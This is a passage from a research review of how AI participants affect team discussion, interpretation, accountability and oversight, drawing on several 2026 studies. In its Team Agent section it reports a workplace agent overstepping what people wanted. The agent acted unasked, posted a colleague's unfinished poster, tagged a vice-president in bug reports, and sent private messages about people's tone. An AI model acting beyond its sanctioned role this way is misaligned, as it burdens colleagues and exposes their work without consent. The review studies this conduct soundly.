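An experiment that compared teams of two and three people, each with and without an AI, would resolve the biggest uncertainty. Researchers would need about 64 teams of each of the four kinds, or 640 people, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two kinds. This is feasible, since Yan and colleagues recruited more people than that online. Researchers could then add versions of the AI that differ in one respect, such as how many words it may write, whether it gives opinions or only asks questions, and whether the group knows it is an AI.

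Group Communication Analysis can score a thousand chats with little effort, but human readers should check a sample to see who is answering whom, and the software should score how much people build on each other's contributions separately from how much they build on the AI's. Giving each team a second task without the AI would also help. If members who had worked with it were slower than the others to ask each other for help, or remembered less about what each other knew, the AI would have harmed the team beyond the conversation itself. If neither happened, a few less responsive minutes in a chat would matter little.

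Studies of strangers in a single session can't show whether this wears off as people get used to the AI, or whether colleagues come to trust each other less over months. To find out, companies could introduce an AI participant to their teams in random order and compare how often members write to each other in teams that have it and in teams still waiting for it. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* makes a prediction that could be tested this way: under time pressure, people in teams using AI will communicate less with each other and more with the AI than people in comparable teams without it. The count should exclude messages that only pass on what the AI wrote, because otherwise a team could appear to be talking more when its members are mostly forwarding text to each other.

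## How groups interpret unclear material when an AI offers a reading

The students who debated the stranded climber had to decide what rescuers owe a reckless person, a question with no answer key. A group facing this kind of ambiguity has to compare how its members see the situation, and an AI participant can offer its own reading, such as a summary or a list of themes. Several researchers fear that members will then stop interpreting the material too early, but so far they have argued this more than they have tested it.

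### How a summary can close the question

*Beyond One User and One Model* (Wang and Kuang, 2026) describes how teams analyse interviews. Several analysts read overlapping parts of the transcripts, attach short labels called codes to passages, argue about what a passage means, and revise a shared list of codes as they go. Wang and Kuang think the quality of the result depends on the arguing.

Suppose the software company that is losing customers interviews 12 people who left. Ann from sales, Ben from engineering and Chloe from customer support read the transcripts. One customer says that after the second outage she looked at her bill and wondered what she was paying for. Ann codes the passage as price and Ben as reliability. Chloe notices that nobody rang the customer after the outage, so she codes it as neglect. To agree on a code, they have to check the other transcripts to see whether the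 people who complained about price had also had outages. Most of them had. The three conclude that customers put up with the price until an outage made them look at it, an explanation none of them started with.

Now suppose Ann pastes the transcripts into a chatbot before anybody has read more than two of them. The chatbot replies that the main theme, found in nine of the 12 interviews, is "poor value for money", and Ann posts this reply in the group chat. According to the argument, the following then happens.

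1. The task changes. Instead of working out why these people left, the members have to decide whether the theme looks right, which takes a minute.
2. It looks right to all three, for different reasons. Ann takes it to mean price. To Ben, a service that keeps failing is poor value, and to Chloe, so is one that ignores its customers.
3. Since everybody agrees, nobody gives a reason, and the three explanations never meet.
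4. Anyone who opens a transcript later finds complaints about value, because that is what they are looking for. Nobody mentions the customer who left because a blind colleague couldn't use the new menus, since she is not in the summary.

The company cuts its prices, and the outages continue.

Guan and Rieh worry about ready-made syntheses, and they use a literature review as an example. Somebody who gets a review from an AI skips the work of grouping papers into themes, comparing their definitions, and changing the themes when a new paper doesn't fit. Guan and Rieh also raise a problem of trust. When Ann posts a theme, her teammate Ben can't tell whether she used the AI to check her own interpretation or instead of forming one. He may redo work he would normally have trusted, or accept it without the discussion the group needed.

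Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, emphasize timing. A group's understanding moves from vague to clear, and an insight offered while it is still vague can direct everyone to one perspective before anyone has verified it. An AI usually offers its insight at that stage because it finishes reading first. It may also not know what the members know about each other. Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2026), in *How Much Can AI Understand?*, studied how experienced Wikipedia editors make sense of discussions and concluded that an AI working from the text alone can misrepresent a group with its own norms, hierarchy and history.

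Wang and Kuang's paper and Guan and Rieh's are position papers, which argue for a view without testing it, and my example is invented. Wang and Kuang do cite controlled experiments by Kuang and others on usability evaluation, in which people watch recordings of someone using a product and look for problems. When an AI volunteered suggestions before the evaluators had done their own analysis, it encouraged confirmation bias, but when it made them afterwards, the evaluators used them as a check. These experiments give some support to steps 1 and 4. Steps 2 and 3, which concern what the members fail to tell each other, have no such support.

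AI output can also reveal that team members interpret the same material differently. In *When Teams Embrace AI*, a pair generated pictures to go with a poem, and one member thought their mood didn't match the poem's tone. Her view changed when she heard how her partner interpreted them. Pictures obviously need interpreting, so the pair had to talk about them, whereas "poor value for money" looks like a finished interpretation. If this is the difference that matters, a vague or unfinished contribution from an AI may be better for discussion than a polished one.

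### Designs for keeping it open

Guan and Rieh propose five principles for workspaces that people and AI agents share. The right-hand column applies each to the interview team.

| Principle | What it could mean for Ann, Ben and Chloe |
|---|---|
| Representations with several layers that people can edit | Transcripts, marked passages, codes and explanations sit side by side, and Ben can move a passage from "price" to "outage". |
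| Finding and bridging gaps in understanding | An agent points out that no explanation covers the customer with the blind colleague. |
| Critical engagement with information | The members rearrange the evidence themselves instead of receiving a finished theme. |
| Verifiability | Ann can show which passages led her to "price". |
| Accountability | Everyone can see who proposed which interpretation and how the shared account has changed. |

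In this design, each person works with a partner agent and submits results when they are ready. Another agent treats each submission as a candidate for the shared account and suggests where it fits, but people can reject it. A third agent records who contributed what. When two explanations compete, the workspace keeps both, each with its evidence. In the running example, the financial analyst's colleague submits a rival hypothesis that gives more weight to revised earnings, and it stays next to the analyst's until the two of them have examined it.

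Wang and Kuang propose similar but simpler measures. Every theme from a model should link to the quotations behind it. The team should decide at which stages the model may contribute. A senior analyst could, for example, keep it out of the first round of coding so that junior colleagues read the raw material. The system should also routinely raise counter-themes and awkward cases, because challenging a senior colleague's interpretation is socially risky and nobody on the team has to take that risk if the software does it.

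Wang and Kuang admit that a system that chooses which disagreements to show a team is arguably interpreting the data already. They place themselves between more than 400 qualitative researchers, who rejected generative AI for analysis that depends on the researcher's own perspective, and Stefano De Paoli, who replied that the group had confused replacing the researcher with assisting one. I think the system is interpreting, but it does less harm than one that offers a single theme, because members can open the quotations and find out that they disagree with its reading. Both designs also take time, and a team that looks at the quotations behind every theme may spend as long as it would have spent reading the transcripts.

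### Early and late access in 148 teams

The largest relevant experiment used product ideas rather than interviews. For *Too Late to Prune* (2026), Huang, Yu and colleagues put 444 students at a Chinese university into teams of three in February and March 2026. Each team had to combine two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar, into one or more new products. The teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 minutes selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes on a final review. In the paper, "the screen" means the selection that starts at minute 15, when a team compares its ideas and drops most of them.

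The AI assistant, DeepSeek V3.2, received the team's recent chat messages, but only the member who asked it a question saw the answer, unless that person pasted it into the chat. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of five schedules. Four experts then rated every proposal, mostly for originality, without knowing where it came from.

| When the AI was available | Teams | Distinct ideas in members' drafts at minute 15 | Of these, the team's own | Submitted text that existed by minute 15 | Proposals submitted | Mean rating |
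|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 29 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 22% | 2.1 | 4.39 |
| While collecting ideas | 30 | 19.8 | 1.3 | 71% | 2.9 | 4.88 |
| While collecting ideas, with a warning under every answer | 29 | 13.6 | 1.3 | 51% | 2.2 | 4.71 |
| While selecting and developing | 30 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5% | 3.6 | 4.52 |
| Throughout | 30 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 32% | 2.5 | 4.87 |

Teams that had the AI early scored 0.36 points (0.62 standard deviations) higher than teams that had it late, although both had it for 15 minutes and asked it a similar number of questions. The p-value was 0.018 before correction for multiple comparisons, 0.048 after the correction Huang and colleagues had planned, and above 0.05 under stricter corrections. Teams with late access did not score detectably higher than teams without AI.

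Huang and colleagues explain the gain with a model in which teams draw ideas at random and keep the best. The two best of four random draws from a normal distribution average about 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, and the two best of 20 average about 1.64. Their version of this calculation predicts that having 20 ideas instead of four would raise the rating by 0.46 points, and the teams with early access gained 0.49 over teams without AI. The calculation assumes that a team always recognises its best ideas, but the people with AI at Procter & Gamble picked their own best idea less often than pairs without it. It also treats the 20 ideas as independent, although ideas from one model tend to resemble each other.

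The late teams are more interesting for a study of interpretation, because the AI led them to search for ideas again. They had just collected ideas and been told to choose among them, but 29 percent of their questions to the AI were about new ideas, compared with 11 percent at the same stage for the early teams, which had the AI from the start. Very little of what the late teams submitted came from before the selection stage. But the renewed search did not lead to much comparing. Of the AI's suggestions to the late teams, 9.6 percent ended up in the submission without ever appearing in the team chat, compared with 3.9 percent for the early teams, so a member could add a proposal that the others had never discussed.

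The teams that received AI ideas first did best, which seems to contradict the argument about early closure. But they also wrote down only 1.3 ideas of their own, a third as many as teams without AI, and spent the selection stage mostly choosing among the model's ideas. That may do no harm when the task is to invent a refrigerator with a calendar, because an idea's value doesn't depend on who had it. On the interview team, though, Ben's reading of a transcript includes what he knows about the outages, and if he never writes it down, the group loses evidence that the AI can't replace.

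Both this experiment and the usability studies are consistent with having people write down their own reading first, then see the AI's, and only then choose. Huang and colleagues interpret an earlier study along these lines, in which writers who consulted a model before thinking for themselves converged on its suggestions, while those who consulted it afterwards did not. Both groups consulted the model before selecting anything. The new experiment did not vary the order within the first 15 minutes, so it can't confirm this interpretation.

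The experiment's results also depended on who judged the proposals, since the task had no answer key. Huang and colleagues had ten language models score the same proposals with the same instructions. Both the experts' and the models' scores indicated that access to AI helped, but the models' scores showed no difference between early and late access. The advantage of early access would also have disappeared if teams had received an extra 0.46 points for each proposal, because teams with late access submitted more. The experts agreed with each other only modestly.

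The warning told members that the AI's output might not be accurate or comprehensive and urged them to discuss it with their team. It reduced the share of submitted sentences that closely matched the AI's from 65 to 47 percent, but the ratings did not detectably change. If a company put a disclaimer under each summary, it would probably do little to prevent early closure.

### Working out clues against the clock

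The puzzles in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' escape room have correct solutions, so they test interpretation only in part. But the groups had to work out what a symbol or a coloured strip was for, and the peer agent, Ava, offered plausible but often wrong readings. In one puzzle, it suggested treating the green boxes in a strip as 1 and the yellow ones as 0 to get a binary number. The strip actually showed the order in which to press green and yellow buttons on another display.

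Six groups of four colleagues at a Honda research institute each played three 20-minute sessions in the same room. One session had no AI. In the other two, an AI agent spoke up every three minutes, either Ava with a new thought or Fiona, the facilitator, with a summary.

Groups scored significantly higher with the facilitator than with the peer agent (p = 0.006). Sessions without AI fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The paper's averages of 14.5, 9.3 and 4.7 are evidently ranks among the 18 sessions, not points out of 15, since their mean is 9.5, the average of the numbers from 1 to 18. They show the order of the conditions but not how many more puzzles a group solved. Members also reported a higher workload with Ava than in the other two conditions.

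The interviews suggest why Ava's readings did not help more. In several groups, everyone stopped to interpret its latest thought instead of dividing the puzzle between them. Members of two groups began to wait for its thoughts and talked to each other less. One participant explained, "I just trusted her completely—I thought we were dumb to understand." In another group, a man was so impressed by the first thought that he turned his attention to the AI, then lost faith in it when a teammate solved the same part more simply. People also typed questions to Ava without telling their teammates, who then had to ask what it had answered.

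Not every group had this experience. One credited Ava's hints with most of its progress, and others valued a suggestion that came when they were stuck. But members' judgements of the two agents were unreliable. Nobody credited Fiona for the higher scores, and people thought Ava had helped their coordination more. They could see when Ava contributed an idea, while Fiona's summaries repeated what they had just discussed. A team's opinion is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI helped it understand something.

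There were six groups, so only two saw each puzzle with each kind of AI, and one puzzle was much easier than the others. Trust also carried over from one AI to the next. After a bad session with Ava, one participant discouraged her team from reading Fiona's summaries. A current model would be right more often than the 2025 models behind Ava, which should raise the scores. It might also make people more willing to wait for its next contribution, which matters when the material has no solution.

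### Judging a reading that may be wrong

A team that receives an AI's interpretation often has less to check it against than it would with a colleague's. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, gave GPT-4 ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot and compared its analysis with that of online workers who had done the same task in earlier research. When GPT-4 could choose its own approach, it found 10 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key, six of them in full, against four for the workers. But it mentioned only six of the relevant facts, none of them completely, while the workers recorded 17 in full. For example, the key has one character depositing cheques drawn on another's account at a named bank, but an AI version included only that the two had "financial ties", which is enough to suggest a conspiracy but too vague to check.

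GPT-4 is an old model, and the comparison used only one set of documents. A current model would supply the account details if asked, but people who request a summary usually want a short one and may not ask for them.

Hussain and Sveen (2026), in *Collective Sensemaking in Generative AI Contexts*, found that when teams have trouble evaluating AI output, they experiment repeatedly, rely on rough cues, judge plausibility, refine their view in hindsight, and negotiate the verdict among themselves. For the interview team, this might mean running the transcripts through the chatbot again to see whether "poor value for money" comes back, noticing whether the chatbot quotes anyone, asking whether the theme fits the customers they remember, and changing their minds when a price cut doesn't bring anyone back.

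The last two practices match Weick's account of sensemaking. The first, running the same prompt twice, is a weak check because a model can be consistently wrong. Hussain and Sveen describe how teams reach a verdict, not how often the verdict is right. Still, the negotiation they observed is encouraging because it shows that at least some teams treat an AI's output as something to discuss.

### An AI that argues against the emerging view

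If an AI can lead a group to settle a question too early, perhaps it can also lead the group to reconsider. Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option, whatever that member believes. But dissent is most persuasive when it is sincere, and people in the role worry about whether the others will accept them. Wang and Kuang want a language model to take over the role because it has no place in the group to lose.

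*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to use GPT-3.5 as a devil's advocate in group decisions. Groups recruited online predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They also saw predictions from another AI, which the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. This second AI was right 66 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent for Black defendants with few previous offences. The devil's advocate challenged either the second AI's prediction or the group's majority view. It either asked some critical questions at the start or took part throughout the discussion.

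An advocate that argued against the majority made no significant difference to how well the groups used the AI's predictions. One that argued against the AI's prediction throughout the discussion did help groups decide when to rely on it, though mainly on the kinds of case that the AI had seen in training, where its bias was less of a problem. The groups with this second advocate performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. Like the escape room players, they were poor judges of what had helped them, so choosing a version by user satisfaction would have meant rejecting the most useful one.

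Unlike these predictions, the decisions in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) had no correct answer. The study put 96 Korean participants into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group chose a team leader to promote in one task and a contractor in the other. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one, and the seniors were to decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group did one task without AI and one with GPT-4o, which posted a gentle objection or question after every eight messages. In half of the groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages without the seniors knowing, and the AI reworded them and posted them as its own.

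| Juniors' average ratings, out of 7 | No AI | AI objects | AI objects and passes on the junior's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the decision process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |

Final decisions stayed largely the same and matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. The juniors enjoyed the discussion more when the AI objected, although they did not feel safer. One said that having another dissenting voice kept them from standing out. Another said the objections loosened the atmosphere and made the seniors' point of view easier to see, so the AI's dissent seems to have moved that junior toward the seniors' view.

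Having the AI pass on a junior's view anonymously backfired. Juniors expected their opinions to carry more weight coming from the AI, but then saw the seniors disregard them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. This is a problem for the hope that software can remove the social risk of disagreeing. That risk is part of what makes a colleague's objection worth hearing, because she would not take it for a point she didn't believe in. An AI's routine objections carry no such risk, so people can discount them.

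Each version with AI had only 12 juniors. The seniors were also playing a role that required caution, so changing their minds would have meant disobeying their instructions. Real managers may be easier or harder to persuade. An earlier report, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), also describes the AI's effect on decisions as subtle. It quotes remarks from juniors almost identical to those in the later paper, so the two probably share some sessions and shouldn't count as separate confirmations. It also proposes that moderate dissent improves decisions and satisfaction while too much overloads the group, but labels this a hypothetical model.

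In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, the devil's advocate messages argued for a rival candidate, which could reopen only part of the question. The instructions forbade GPT-5 to suggest that some attributes might matter more than others, which was sensible in a task with a fixed rule for choosing. In an ambiguous case, people disagree about exactly which attributes matter. An objection that might help Ann, Ben and Chloe is that price may be only the last thing customers mentioned. None of these experiments had an AI challenge how a group framed its problem rather than which option it preferred.

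There is little evidence that AI dissent leads groups to reopen a question. AI dissent can change how a discussion feels, and it helped groups question another machine's prediction, but neither Chiang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues found that it shifted a majority of people.

### What would settle it

No one has yet shown that a group with an AI participant interprets ambiguous material better or worse than it would have without one, although people often recommend AI participants to help teams decide under uncertainty. Researchers have tested whether AI participants help when teams are missing facts, and the results conflict. When teams have to work out what the facts mean, researchers have instead measured ratings of product ideas, puzzle scores and how satisfied people were.

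Interpretations are difficult to score without an answer key, but one way to do it is to test the predictions teams make from them. For example, researchers could interview 20 departed customers of a real company and give teams 12 of the transcripts. Each team would write an account of why people left, then predict what the other eight said and which of several offers would bring them back. Several accounts could do well, but if customers left because of outages, an account attributing their departure to pricing should do badly.

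To test for early closure directly, the researchers could have every member write down a private reading before the discussion and another after it. They could then count how many of the different readings came up in conversation. They could also give some teams AI summaries that leave out three customers who don't fit the main pattern, and record who notices.

The teams would work in one of these ways:

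- without AI
- with an AI summary before anybody reads the transcripts
- with the same summary after the members have written their own readings
- with two rival AI readings and the quotations behind each
- with an AI that offers no reading and only shows where the members' codes differ
- with an AI that questions how the team has framed the problem

An AI working alone should do the same prediction task as the teams. If it beat all of them, it would be hard to object to its summary for cutting their discussion short.

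This would take roughly 1,150 people in teams of three, with about 64 teams for each arrangement, enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Huang and colleagues also suggest varying the time of selection as well as the time the AI arrives. Their teams always selected at minute 15, so they can't fully separate the effect of the AI arriving before the selection from the effect of it arriving early.

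A first experiment could use groups of strangers, but they have no shared history for an AI to misread. To test the concern that Cho and colleagues raise, researchers would need established teams working on their own material, such as a support department reading the complaints it receives. The AI might take "the usual problem" literally, while the team would know at once that it means the March outage.

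## What happens when an AI colleague stays in a workplace

Over months, a support team develops shorthand such as "the usual problem." An AI that stayed with the team could learn this shorthand, as a new employee would, and the people could learn when to listen to the AI and when to ignore it. Experiments that last an hour or a day are too short for either kind of learning. The evidence on longer periods comes from interviews with people who had an agent in their team, an experiment with managers, some of whose companies already list AI agents as staff, and a survey of office workers. None of the three followed the same teams over time and measured how they changed.

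### Five months with Team Agent

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied Team Agent, which more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The agent had its own account, so it could read and write in chats, shared documents and bug lists as a colleague would, and each team's copy had its own memory. People could tag it with requests, but it also acted unasked, for example by filing bug reports, proposing meetings, and privately messaging people about their tone. It wrote about a quarter of the 41,000 turns in its conversations.

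In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, mostly software engineers, for about 45 minutes each. They picked both people who liked the agent and people who didn't, so the interviews show what can happen but not how often. Eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less, and four of those for only a week. The researchers all work for Google, and some built the agent. However, the interviewers had no part in its design, and the developers saw only anonymised quotations.

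People's reactions ranged from "lifesaver" to something they had to watch constantly.

| What Team Agent did | Reaction | What it needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested turning a long exchange in the chat into a meeting | Welcome | How long the exchange had gone on |
| Asked two people who were filling a 1,500-person channel to use a side thread | Welcome | Who was writing, and how much |
| Found a design document that had been lost in the chat for a month | Welcome; a technical lead approved the design | Where the file was |
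| Proposed a meeting to people who were debating an idea | Unwelcome | That they were enjoying the debate |
| Tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports | Unwelcome | That vice-presidents don't fix bugs |
| Marked differences between versions of a document as errors | Unwelcome | Which version was current |
| Posted a link to a colleague's unfinished poster | Unwelcome | That the colleague wasn't ready to show it |

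The welcome interventions mostly relied on information that software can find in a chat or folder. The other interventions required knowing how the team worked, which people rarely write down.

The poster is a borderline case. Its author had left a draft in the team's folder. When someone asked how it was going, the author replied that it looked good and they couldn't wait to show everybody. Team Agent then posted the link. It had access to the file and a colleague had just asked about the poster, but most people would understand from the author's reply that they planned to show it later. A better model might have understood that too. But no model could work out from the chat alone what a particular vice-president wants to hear about, so somebody would have to tell it.

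These mistakes took up other people's time. One team arrived in the morning to find notifications about a string of comments that Team Agent had left on their documents, and many of the developers stopped their work to deal with them. The agent's meeting proposals caused a smaller problem, which one participant described as a "social obligation". When the agent suggested that two colleagues meet, one of them had to turn down a meeting that neither had wanted.

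Team Agent's private messages about tone divided people most. When an engineering lead told it in front of everybody to stop talking, it replied privately that it would have preferred to hear this offline, and the lead was impressed enough to share a screenshot. On another team, it messaged somebody about the mood of a joke, not recognising the sarcasm. One participant on that team was "freaked" out, and another person felt they had to be positive all the time in case the agent complained.

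In response, some people set up private chats without the agent to discuss hiring or just to talk freely. One participant suspected that the team was using its chat less. Another noticed that when the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with it and didn't answer. Qadri and colleagues didn't count messages before and after the agent arrived, so these two observations are only impressions. If they are right, an agent can make a team chat less useful even when nobody has a particular complaint about the agent.

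The developers kept what people told Team Agent privately out of group chats, as OpenAI did in ChatGPT. Some participants found this limiting. One contrasted the agent with a good programme manager, whom you can tell something in private because she will use it discreetly in the meeting. But participants also doubted that the agent would be discreet, and pointed out that even engineers don't always know what they may share.

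#### What the researchers recommend

Qadri and colleagues think Team Agent had too much freedom too early. They recommend that an agent start with small tasks and gain permission to act unasked only as the team comes to trust it. One interviewee's team had already done this by treating the agent as a new hire and keeping it to internal chats, where a mistake was easy to correct. The researchers also want teams to agree to an agent instead of having it imposed on them. People who felt they had no say were less forgiving of its errors, and one complained about private messages even though the system let each team decide who could receive them.

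They also recommend that companies write a code of conduct for agents, decide who is responsible for what an agent does, and set aside some conversations for people only. They suggest that chat and document programs mark an agent's actions clearly and let people undo a whole series of its edits at once. Teams should also be able to adjust an agent's manner, since some people trusted it more for being friendly and others strongly disliked its emojis.

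### An employee called ALEX-3

Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that 23 percent of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart. The managers were taking part in a study by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at the Boston Consulting Group on whether calling an AI an employee changes how carefully people check its work. *Harvard Business Review* published an article on the study in May 2026, and a longer paper followed in July.

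*AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026) describes an experiment in which each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, such as job descriptions or budgets, that the researchers had planted errors in. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to be told that the documents came from an AI tool, from a human employee they supervised, or from "ALEX-3, an AI employee" they supervised. Managers in the same field saw the same drafts with the same errors, so any difference in behavior between the groups was likely due to the label.

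BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18 percent fewer errors when the author was an AI employee. They also assigned nine percentage points less responsibility to the individual and eight points more to the AI. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* adds that managers were 44 percent more likely to rely on someone else to double-check the work.

These figures make the effect sound more general than it was. Krass reports that the differences between the groups were not statistically significant across all 813 usable responses. The large difference appeared among managers whose companies already had AI employees. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* puts the drop in errors caught in that group at about 16 percent. The 18 and 16 percent figures are probably two estimates of the same effect. If 23 percent of the usable responses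 came from such companies, the comparison rests on roughly 60 managers for each label.

The experiment randomised only the label each manager saw. It can therefore show that the label made managers at companies with AI employees less careful, but not why it affected them and hardly anyone else. Months of working with AI employees may have taught these managers to leave the checking to others, or companies that put AI on the organisation chart may already have had more relaxed reviewers. Only the first explanation would mean that the effect grows with time.

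Wiles thinks the word "employee" makes managers feel they are delegating, and that they assume their company wouldn't have given them a bad worker. That can't be the whole explanation, because managers reviewed most carefully when they thought a human employee had written the documents, and a company presumably tries to hire good people too. Perhaps managers feel a person will learn from their corrections. They may also expect a person to make mistakes and software to be accurate, although the "AI tool" label should then have had the same effect.

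People also hand off checking to others more readily when doing so is free. In the control group, 98 percent of managers asked for an extra review when it was free, and 45 percent did when it had a cost. A company could charge for extra reviews, but it would then lose some worthwhile ones.

### The case for names and roles

One reason companies give agents names and job titles is that people have to accept a system before it can help them. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, argues that treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluation, makes their contribution easier to understand and increases adoption. Fortune (2026) says that calling agents coworkers is "directionally right" because they will increasingly coordinate tasks and shape decisions, but warns that people may relax their judgement when agents are useful and fluent.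 One team with Team Agent gave it a name and female pronouns, and the team member who took part in the study trusted the agent more because it had a personality.

The experiment does not support the part of this argument about the label. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that managers who read about an AI employee were no more likely to intend to adopt AI. They were 7 percent more worried that it would replace them and had 10 percent less trust in how their workplace would use it.

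But a label in a 20-minute task is a poor test of Fuller's proposal. ALEX-3 had a name and a supervisor but lacked the proposal's other elements, such as limits on what it could do or a record of its past performance. Those could help people use an agent even if nobody calls it an employee, and the teams that kept Team Agent to low-stakes tasks were setting a similar limit. Matthew Kropp of BCG, who worked on the experiment, wants companies to expect the change in behaviour and manage it, but doesn't tell them to avoid names or organisation charts.

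### Who answers for the group's decision

Suppose Ann, Ben and Chloe hire candidate B after an AI participant summarises their discussion. The summary leaves out Chloe's remark that B missed deadlines in his last job, and B soon starts missing deadlines. Ann relied on the summary. Ben noticed the omission but assumed Chloe had changed her mind. Chloe thought the others had weighed her remark. The manager who set up the AI wasn't in the meeting. All four have a reasonable excuse for their part in the committee's bad decision.

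Wiles proposes that every agent should have a human owner who is responsible when it does something wrong. The owner would have to fix the agent but can't sit in every meeting, so it is still unclear who should have noticed the omission. Having an owner might even make the group less careful. The managers in the experiment passed checking on to other people, and members of a group always have somebody to pass it to. Nobody has tested whether people in groups do this more than managers working alone.

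An AI's job title is also a poor guide to its authority. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) classifies workplace AI by its place in the chain of decisions. A system that suggests diagnoses to clinicians is an assistant, because overriding it is a normal part of their job. A system is a manager when the organisation expects people to follow its recommendations and makes them justify any departure. By this test, an AI that only summarises can become a manager. If Chloe has to explain to the others why she disagrees with the summary, but nobody has to explain why they agree, the summary has become the group's default decision.

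LSI, a British higher education institution, sees accountability as something an organisation designs through its data, its oversight and its records of how people made decisions, and puts less weight on who pressed "approve". Companies do need these things, particularly when a small error rate produces hundreds of incidents a day. But people in a well-designed system still need to know which part they are responsible for.

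A workable division of responsibility might put the owner in charge of what the agent can see, what its instructions are and when it may speak. The members would remain responsible for the decision, and before each vote one of them would compare the AI's summary with what people had said. Members could take turns doing this so that everybody stays in practice. The check would take the hiring committee ten minutes, which is worth spending to avoid hiring the wrong person but too long for most daily decisions. It also fails if the others stop reading the summary because one member is checking it.

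People outside the group may judge responsibility differently from those inside it. In the studies of moral mistakes by pairs, people blamed a human more when the partner was an AI than when it was another human. Managers reviewing ALEX-3's documents assigned less responsibility to individuals than managers who thought a tool had produced the documents. These results are compatible because the first compares an AI with a person and the second compares two names for an AI. Together they suggest that somebody working with an "AI employee" could feel less responsible and check less, but still get the blame.

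### Asking the AI instead of a colleague

An AI can also affect a team without joining its conversations, if members ask it the questions they used to ask each other. Brouwers (2026), in *AI can make everyone work faster. What happens to the team?*, gives an example from Josette Gevers, who studies teams at Eindhoven University of Technology. Two software developers, Bob and Inge, each get stuck and ask an AI instead of each other. Both get a sensible answer and finish sooner, but then find that their solutions don't fit together. Talking to each other would probably have revealed this, and would also have helped each learn how the other thinks.

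In October 2026 Kate Niederhoffer, Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues published a survey of more than 1,000 desk workers in 20 industries in *Harvard Business Review*. It seems to show that many people now ask AI instead of their colleagues. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that trust and coordination were at least 20 percent lower where people did this. *AI at Work* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports, from what appears to be the same survey, that 20 percent of respondents habitually went to AI rather than to their colleagues, and 49 percent said that teammates came to them less often because they asked AI first.

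Those two percentages can both be true, because one person who stops asking questions may have stopped asking five colleagues. But respondents can see only that the questions have stopped, and some may be guessing at the reason.

Niederhoffer and colleagues are suitably cautious in writing that trust and coordination "seemed to erode", because a survey that asks people only once about their AI use and their team can't show whether the AI use or the erosion came first. Some people may have lost touch with their colleagues because they asked an AI, while others may have turned to the AI because they didn't trust their colleagues. The article mentions fear of judgement as a motive for avoiding a colleague, and this fear is presumably greater in teams with little trust.

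The 20 percent gap could arise even if AI had no effect on trust. Suppose 600 of 1,000 workers are in healthy teams and rate their trust at 8 out of 10, while 400 are in strained teams and rate it at 5. Suppose also that 20 percent of people in the healthy teams ask AI first, compared with 70 percent in the strained teams. The 400 people who ask AI first would then have an average trust of 5.9, which is 20 percent lower than the average of 7.4 among the other 600. Another factor could also cause both low trust and asking AI first, such as layoffs that leave people too busy to help each other and unsure whom to trust. And since the same person reports on the AI and the team, a bad week can affect both answers.

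The survey result probably reflects all of these. Some real effect is plausible because students in laboratory studies felt less belonging with an AI teammate, though the AI in those studies had replaced a student. Surveying the same workers every few months would show whether trust fell before or after they began to rely on AI, but a change at work could still have affected both.

Gevers suggests that colleagues write prompts together, because discussing what to ask can reveal that they have different assumptions. An agent in the team's chat might help reveal some of these differences without extra meetings, since Inge would see Bob's question even if the agent answered it. But if she takes the agent's reply to mean that Bob no longer needs her, she may say nothing, as happened in some teams with Team Agent.

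### Less checking as the agent improves

The advice to give an agent more freedom as it earns trust runs into a problem that grows with time. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that motivating people to oversee AI can become harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose checking a document takes effort worth $10 to the person doing it. If the AI makes a mistake in one document in ten, a reward of $100 for each mistake found makes checking worthwhile. If it makes a mistake in one in a thousand, the reward has to be $10,000. Without such a reward, skipping the check is sensible from the person's own point of view.

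So a team that gives its agent more freedom after six good months will do so just when its members are paying least attention. That may still be the right choice, because a reliable agent needs less checking. But the agent's record comes from easy tasks, and with more freedom it will face harder ones. It would be safer to check closely again whenever the agent gets a new kind of task, however well it did the old ones.

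Other effects may fade. Smashing Magazine's *The "Bug-Free" Workforce* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which automation lowered team performance and increased coordination failures, especially in the short term. Teams may need a few weeks to adjust, in which case an hour-long experiment would measure only the early harm.

### A year-long trial

Companies could study the long-term effects of an AI colleague by introducing an agent team by team, in random order, over a year. They will probably replace the underlying model partway through, a problem that short experiments don't have. Staggered starts would help because, after the change, teams that started in January and teams that started in June would be using the same model with different amounts of experience. Researchers could then separate the effect of experience from that of the new model.

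The trial would need to measure:

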